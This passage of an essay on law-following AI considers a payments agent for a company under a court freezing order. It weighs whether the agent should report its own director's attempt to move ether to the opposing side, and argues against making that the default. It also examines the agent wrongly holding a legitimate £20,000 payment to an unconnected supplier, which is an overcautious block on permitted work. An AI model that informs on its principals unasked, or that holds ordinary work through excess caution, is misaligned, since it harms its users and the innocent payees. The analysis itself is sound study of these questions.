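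At 10:00, the solicitor confirms the order with the court. If the director was worried about the wallet's security, she can ask the applicant's lawyers to agree in writing to moving the ether to a wallet that needs two signatures. The agent starts listing assets for the disclosure order, and the finance director confirms that Rowan Ltd has no connection with the company. Rowan's £20,000 goes out at 11:00, six hours late.

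### Whether to tell the applicant

The applicant doesn't know about the 07:00 instruction. The strongest reason for the agent to report it is that refusing may achieve very little. If the director has his own copy of the key, he can send the ether himself as soon as the agent refuses. An immediate warning might let the applicant ask a judge for help, or at least notify the exchanges where the coins are likely to go.

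One argument against the agent reporting its user is that it could be as mistaken or deceived here as when a director leaves a wallet off an affidavit, and at 07:01 nobody has verified the order. If agents routinely informed on their users, the respondents most likely to hide assets would be the first to switch to agents that didn't, leaving honest companies under surveillance by their own software. O'Keefe and colleagues define law-following AI as AI that refuses illegal orders and illegal means, which does not include reporting the person who gave the order.

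The better default is again for the agent to refuse and tell the company's solicitor, but a court can change it. The judge in Fibula's case required the company to report payments above a set amount, and a judge could order Company R to have its agent notify the applicant's lawyers of any attempt to move the ether. Reporting would then be part of obeying the order. The company would know about this requirement and could argue against it at the return hearing. An applicant who fears a particular director has good reason to ask for such a term, but would have to justify departing from the model order.

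### What a wrongly delayed payee is owed

Rowan Ltd did nothing wrong but waited six hours for its money. The agent has no legal duty to Rowan, so any claim is against Company R. The order would give Company R a weak defence for the delay, because the business exception allowed the payment all along. Rowan would also struggle to claim under the applicant's undertaking to compensate other people, because the applicant would argue that the agent's mistake, not the order, caused the loss.

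It is fair for Company R to bear the cost, because it chose a cautious agent and benefits from the lower risk of contempt. Making companies pay for every mistaken hold could encourage them to build agents that pay when in doubt, but for short delays the sums are too small to have much effect. Even at 12% interest a year, two days' delay on £20,000 costs about £13. A longer hold could cost much more, because a supplier that misses its own payroll may lose customers or staff.

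Deciding how much to tell the payee is harder. Rowan needs to know that its money is late and when to expect it, so it can make other arrangements. But if the agent writes that a court has frozen Company R's assets, the news may spread to lenders before the company can answer the claim. The agent can give Rowan most of what it needs by truthfully saying that the payment is under review, when the next update will come, and whom to call. If Rowan asks directly whether there is a court order, the agent should pass the question to that contact and should not deny that the order exists.

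Once the mistake is clear, the agent should first pay Rowan and then correct its record of who is connected with the company, so that next month's invoice is not held for the same reason. If it has already told a bank or another company's agent that Rowan might be connected, it should send them the correction too.
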